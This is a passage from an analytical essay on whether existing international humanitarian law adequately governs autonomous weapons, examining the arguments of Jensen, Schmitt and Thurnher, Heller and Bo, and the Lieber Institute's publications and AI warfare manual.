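He also borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot who cannot see the target through bad weather relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, while a targeting team that includes a lawyer has already checked that the target is lawful. The example shows that the person releasing a weapon need not personally judge the target, but it does not show that an attack can be lawful when nobody has judged it.

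Jensen treats the remaining duties as tests that a machine might pass:

- **Verifying targets.** The system must be able to distinguish military objectives from civilians, whether or not it reasons as a person does.
- **Choosing weapons and tactics.** The duty applies to every technology alike, so autonomy adds no further legal requirement.
- **Proportionality.** Jensen follows the Japanese scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the "reasonable military commander" standard is not tied to human commanders for ever.
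- **Cancelling an attack.** The system must be able to stop when new information, from outside or from its own sensors, shows that the attack would be unlawful.
- **Choosing between targets.** This inherently requires judgment, Jensen concedes, so the system must be capable of making the choice correctly. He thinks machines might do it well because they can wait and gather information for longer.

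Jensen relies on rigorous weapons reviews to establish that a system can do all this. Schmitt and Thurnher say reviewers generally leave out proportionality and precautions. But reviewers can't leave those rules out if the machine is to apply them itself, so Jensen's position needs a much more demanding review.

He also does not make clear which machines he means. He excludes "cognitive" weapons but includes those that use artificial intelligence or machine learning to adjust their decisions, even though he has just written that artificial intelligence includes cognition. The exclusion matters because a system able to weigh military advantage in an unfamiliar situation might well count as cognitive.

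The larger problem is the inference that no duty exists because states disagree about it. Their disagreement counts against the claim that states have created a new customary rule on human control, which would need their broad acceptance, but it does not settle what Article 57 means. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Later practice counts when it establishes that the parties agree on a meaning. If they disagree, the words still have to be interpreted. States also disagree about whether oil exports that sustain an enemy's war effort are military objectives, and that disagreement does not by itself make it lawful to bomb them.

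On an ordinary reading, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" are people. Jensen's own evidence from the drafting conference supports this reading, because the delegates were arguing about which ranks should carry the burden. But the clause does not require those people to approve every target individually. A commander who sends a system against a tank formation for an hour has decided upon an attack, much as Schmitt and Thurnher suppose. It is harder to describe a week of hunting for targets across a whole province as a single attack that somebody decided upon. The text supports Schmitt and Thurnher's position better than Jensen's, but it leaves open how much a single decision can cover.

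### Whether people judge better

Under Jensen's standard, the comparison between human and machine error is decisive. The two disasters that Schmitt and Thurnher cite are more complicated than they look. The USS *Vincennes* killed 290 people aboard the Iranian airliner, and 26 died in the two Black Hawks, according to the Air Power Development Centre's *Shoot Don't Shoot* (2021). Someone aboard an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller speaking to the fighter pilots did not know this. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown of the helicopters. *Machine Failing*, however, finds that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about the *Vincennes*'s software were central to the risk of an accident.

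Heller accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier. He takes the case of a soldier who meets children playing with realistic toy guns and must recognize from their mother's frightened face that they are harmless. He accepts that this may require a human. But he argues that a fatal mistake is much more likely if the soldier is a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend die.

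Heller also cites laboratory experiments in which police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or harmless objects. The officers mistakenly shot Black men far more often than white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. In Schmitt and Thurnher's terms, their threshold for doubt changed with the target's race. A programmed threshold would not, although biased training data could still distort the estimate the system compares with that threshold.

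Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that setting humans against machines is misconceived, because armed forces mostly combine the two and their errors become entangled. People label the training data and choose the target profiles, and the software then influences what other people decide. She cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes human targets, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. A human formally approved every strike, but a commander who carefully sets limits for an autonomous weapon might exercise more judgment than that. A rule requiring human approval of each target would therefore not be enough to secure real control.

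Bo also doubts that anyone can properly compare human and machine errors. There are few statistics on human targeting errors, and a system's accuracy on test data may not predict its accuracy in a new war. She does not accept that a lack of accountability for mistakes is inevitable. After accidents with automated aircraft, people tended to blame the pilot even where software had taken over much of the control. She wants criminal law to reflect how control is actually distributed, and expects cases to depend more on failures of supervision and on which risks people could foresee.

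Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that his claim is empirical. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would, and the state must show that it does. He expects autonomous weapons to meet this standard fairly soon for some combat in the air and at sea, but perhaps never for close fighting in cities. He adds that his critics assert, without explaining why, that the law always requires human judgment. Much of the law rests on visible facts, such as a soldier's uniform or the raised hands or white flag of a person surrendering.

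This is a good answer on distinction, where testers can count how often a system mistakes a civilian for a soldier, but a weaker one on proportionality. Heller himself wrote in 2023 that the proportionality rule often involves comparing things that have no common measure, such as vital civilian infrastructure and an enemy tank, and he argued that soldiers are no better at this than machines. But if there is no independently correct answer, it is hard to say what the "best application possible" would be. A state could compare a machine's decisions with those of experienced commanders, but that would measure how closely the machine imitates human judgment and could not show that it does better.

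## How far these arguments shaped the Lieber Institute's outlook

Schmitt and Jensen wrote their articles in their own names, but both now work with an institute that teaches future Army officers and publishes widely on the law of war. If the institute has adopted their view of autonomous weapons, that view reaches a much wider audience than the two could reach alone. There is good reason to think the institute has taken up the questions they raised, but less evidence that it shares their conclusions.

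### A law centre inside a military academy

West Point created the institute in 2016 under its Center for the Rule of Law, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *Lieber Institute for Law & Land Warfare*. Shane Reeves, an Army officer who headed the academy's law department, founded it, according to his speaker biography for WyTeacherCon, a teachers' conference. It is named after Francis Lieber, the main author of the code of conduct that the Union army issued in 1863, during the American Civil War. Later treaties on the law of war drew on that code.

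In describing its mission, the Lieber Institute complains of a "troubling lack of unanimity" about the law and promises to keep the law relevant "proactively". This sounds like Jensen's butterfly, which he had described two years before the institute opened. But almost any centre for the law of war would say the same about itself, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

The institute publishes mainly through a blog, *Articles of War*, and a book series with Oxford University Press, Lieber Studies. Each autumn it holds an invitation-only workshop on a subject chosen by that year's Lieber Scholar, and an edited book follows. In 2022 the West Point Association of Graduates listed the Red Cross among the institute's partners. The Red Cross had already called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the institute does not work only with people who think existing law is enough.

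### The 2019 volume

Jensen and Ronald Alcala, an Army major, edited the second book in the Lieber Studies series, *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict* (2019). Schmitt was the general editor and Reeves one of two managing editors. The American Society of International Law has described the series as the institute's flagship publication, so Schmitt and Jensen were both close to the centre of the institute's work within three years of its founding. The book's description opens with the crossbow, Jensen's example from 2013, then turns to whether existing law is "sufficient to regulate new technologies".

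Jensen wrote his own chapter with Alan Hickey. According to the Lieber Institute's *Volume 2 Chapter Abstracts*, it starts from a weakness in the rules on precautions, which oblige armies to do only what is "feasible" to protect civilians. Jensen and Hickey want the accepted meaning of "feasible" to expand with technology, so that the duty becomes stricter while the treaty's wording stays the same. Suppose a commander plans to strike a warehouse. If the commander has only one old aerial photograph, studying it carefully might be all that is feasible. A commander with a small drone that can watch the doors for an hour would have to use it, if time and the enemy allowed.

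This is the best case for relying on existing law that either Schmitt or Jensen has made in connection with the institute, because it shows how an old rule can become stricter without a new treaty. It also corrects the impression left by Jensen's 2014 article, which leaned towards looser limits on autonomous weapons. But the stricter duty would fall mainly on armies that already own the equipment, and the rule does not clearly oblige anyone to buy it.

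Other contributors disagree about precautions. Sean Watts, who now directs the institute's manual on artificial intelligence with Schmitt, warns in his chapter that precautions can hamper military operations. He advises states to reexamine them and to "temper public expectations" of what armies will do, which is hard to reconcile with Jensen's wish to expand the duty. Peter Margulies is closer to Jensen. He argues that software could warn an operator who lacks information, cancel a strike when civilians appear, or detect a planner's confirmation bias.

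Jensen and Alcala evidently did not select only authors who agreed with them. Laura Dickinson, whose chapter proposed the administrative inquiries that Jensen later endorsed, writes there that often nobody may have the intent that criminal liability requires. Schmitt and Thurnher had been much more confident that someone would be accountable. Rebecca Crootof treats a precautionary ban as a serious option, comparing it with waiting and with early regulation.

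### What the institute's founder argued

An article co-written by the institute's founder is a better test of influence than a list of editors. In *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy (2021) see "strong arguments" that existing law is adequate, provided that states interpret and apply it properly. This is close to Schmitt's view, but the footnote cites a 2020 article by Charles Trumbull and a 2014 article by Kenneth Anderson and colleagues instead. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy cite Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch for the narrower point that autonomous weapons do not in themselves violate the law.

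Reeves and colleagues also report the argument that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by aiming more precisely. They take it from a paper the American delegation submitted to the Geneva talks in 2017, although the argument was central to Schmitt and Thurnher's case against a ban.

Most of the article is a forecast, and it relies on Watts. In 2015 Watts had examined earlier attempts to regulate weapons and identified traits that made states more or less willing to accept limits. Applied to autonomous weapons, the traits give a divided answer:

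- **Effectiveness.** States rarely give up weapons that work well, and these promise faster reactions and access to places where communications fail.
- **Novelty.** States have regulated unfamiliar weapons more readily than improved versions of old ones, but submarines and nuclear weapons resisted early limits, so this trait settles little.
- **Deployment.** States accept limits more easily on weapons they do not yet have. Some autonomous systems are already in service, mostly defensive ones under human supervision.
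- **Medical compatibility.** States tend to restrict weapons whose wounds military doctors cannot treat. Autonomous weapons would probably cause ordinary wounds.
- **Disruptiveness.** Strong powers may accept controls on sales to keep the weapons away from small states and armed groups.
- **Notoriety.** Public hostility favours regulation. In a 2018 poll across 26 countries, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, though another study found that American support rose when the weapons would protect American troops.

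The authors conclude that regulation may well fail. This is a prediction about how states will behave, and a supporter of a ban could fully accept it while regretting the outcome.

On timing, they are closer to Jensen than to Schmitt and Thurnher, who thought a ban premature. They warn that states may have only "a very narrow window" to make rules before the technology becomes cheap. Their example is the Islamic State group, which used adapted commercial drones to carry out between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month in Iraq and Syria in 2017.

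### The manual on artificial intelligence

Schmitt's largest current role at the institute is leading the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* with Watts. Klaudia Klonowska is the project's managing director. Drafting began on 15 January 2025, and the institute expects the work to run into 2027. The manual is meant to give commanders and legal advisers a practical guide to how international law applies to artificial intelligence.

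The model is Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual*, which appeared in 2013 with 95 rules and in a second edition in 2017 with 154. Jensen was among the experts for both editions. The experts, serving as individuals, agreed on the rules and added a commentary to each that gives its legal basis and reports where they disagreed. Schmitt's group aimed to state existing law without proposing changes to it.

This method favours the view that existing law suffices, even if nobody intends it to. The experts on artificial intelligence might all agree, for example, that the duty to verify targets applies to an attack planned with software. If they disagree about whether software alone may do the verifying, the commentary can record both opinions, but the group cannot settle the matter by making a new rule, as treaty negotiators could. Many of the arguments for a ban, such as the claim that machines should not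 decide whom to kill, concern what the law ought to be, so they have no natural place in such a book. A reader who finds an existing rule for every problem among the book's 150 rules may easily conclude that the law has no gaps.

The fact that existing law applies to autonomous weapons does not mean that it controls them well enough. The Red Cross holds both that existing law governs these weapons and that states should add to it. An expert group could also read the existing rules strictly and decide, for instance, that Article 57 requires a person to make the decision to attack. Schmitt and Jensen disagree with each other about that.

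A common objection to expert manuals is that states make international law and have not authorized the experts to write them. The statute of the International Court of Justice treats the writings of leading scholars only as a subsidiary means of determining the law. According to Reeves and colleagues, Anderson's group had raised the idea of a guide to autonomous weapons as early as 2014, modeled on the Tallinn Manual but with more input from states.

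Defenders of the manuals answer that the experts do not claim to legislate, and that governments can accept or dispute what they write. The Dutch government arranged for more than fifty states to comment on drafts of the second *Tallinn Manual*, and the Lieber Institute also plans to consult states. This answer is fair for rules that only repeat an accepted treaty, but it is weaker for disputed points, because a government that comments on a draft has not agreed to the result, and a busy legal adviser may cite the rule anyway.

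The choice of participants therefore matters. The project's news items name nine partners. Five are American: three military institutions (the Naval War College, the Army Cyber Institute and a research group at the Air Force Academy) and two university centres. The other four are the University of Reading, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the Netherlands Defence Academy and the National University of Singapore, which has held a workshop for experts from Southeast Asia. None of the nine is in a country that has led the push for a treaty.

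Several of the project's workshops relate to weapons. In May 2025 the University of Texas's Strauss Center brought in AI companies, and in June the Army Cyber Institute held a workshop called "AI on the Battlefield". A week of drafting at the Naval War College that autumn covered the design and use of AI systems at sea, and a 2026 workshop in Copenhagen dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Jensen's university also hosted a workshop, but on operations other than attacks. So the manual is much broader than the dispute over autonomous weapons, and Schmitt's 2013 argument can supply only part of it.

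### Articles of War

Contributors to the institute's blog have more room to disagree. Its *Emerging Technologies* archive lists a 2026 series of at least ten posts on autonomous weapons, with subjects including China, Russia, the United States and the defence industries of Europe and Israel. Most of the titles concern how the law applies, how reviewers should test weapons or who is accountable. An earlier post opens with the claim that it is past time to move on from "discussing whether autonomous weapons should be banned". Another post, a review of a book on machine learning, describes the book as a "cautionary tale" for proponents of the weapons.

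Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, comes closest to Schmitt's practical advice. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, written soon after the December 2021 CCW meeting, he urges the United States to stay in the CCW and resist a separate treaty, which he calls a "siren song". He also thinks people make the real targeting decision when they write the code for a defensive gun that shoots down incoming shells. Schmitt and Thurnher say much the same about judgments made before launch.

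Cox calls the claim that existing rules are adequate "not entirely accurate", because proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, given the information reasonably available, and not on how many civilians died. He argues that promising fewer civilian deaths therefore does not amount to promising better compliance, and that if the deaths themselves are the concern, ideas of accountability will have to change. Although Cox opposes the treaty that supporters of a ban want, his criticism of relying on existing law is sharper than many of them have offered.

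Cox also wants states to agree on what an autonomous weapon is before they negotiate limits, and Reeves and colleagues take a similar position on definitions. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China as supporting a binding instrument once states agree on definitions and scope, so the preference for waiting extends beyond Schmitt's circle.

Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani wrote the series' post on American policy, *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026). They present the case for flexible human judgment sympathetically, then argue that Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system shows how quickly such judgment can become a formality. They call for minimum review procedures, systems that can better explain their outputs and stricter control of high-risk functions. They do not recommend a treaty, but they clearly consider the current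 American standard insufficient.

The post "How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons" takes a more favorable view of delay. It concedes that the final report of the CCW's expert group does "little more than reiterate" existing law, but defends the report's value. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), responding to the same report, instead stressed that 76 states now wanted to move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. The November conference gave states extra time, but whether that is a gain depends on what armies field in the meantime.

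Posts like these are poor evidence of the institute's official position. The blog's editors say that they do not endorse articles or screen them for an agenda, and that writing for the blog does not make an author part of the institute. Mako and Al-Thani, for example, work at research centres focused on Central Asia and the Gulf. The archive does show contributors' interests, and they seldom write about a treaty ban.

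Schmitt himself discussed press reports about Israel's targeting in Gaza on the Lieber Institute's blog, in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He accepted that Israel was using Gospel, a system said to rely on artificial intelligence, but treated the claim that it recommended attacks on private homes as an allegation. Such systems propose targets to people, whereas the weapons he defended in 2013 would attack without human approval. It is therefore hard to tell from his work on Gaza whether his view of autonomous weapons has changed. Directing the manual is consistent with his old position, but also with a belief that states should know what the present law requires before they add to it.

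### Influence or common background

The personal ties are close. Besides his work for the institute, Jensen has written several articles with Watts, including work on states' duties in cyberspace, according to his Brigham Young University CV. People who work together for this long probably influence one another, and an editor can shape a field by choosing which questions to cover.

Without these arguments, the institute would still have taken much the same outlook from the American government. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which predates both of Schmitt's articles, already relied on human judgment and the existing law of war. Mako and Al-Thani report that in March 2026 American delegates in Geneva still refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Reeves, Alcala, Jensen and Cox all served as Army officers, and Schmitt was teaching at a Navy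 college when he wrote his articles. Lawyers with that background could easily reach similar conclusions without learning them from Schmitt.

The footnotes in the founder's article support this second explanation for the broad claim that existing law is adequate. Schmitt's influence is easier to show on the narrower point for which Reeves and colleagues do cite him, and it may grow through the manual. If the manual's experts accept that a commander can make the necessary judgments before launch, legal advisers in many armies will be able to consult that interpretation, even if their governments never agreed to it.
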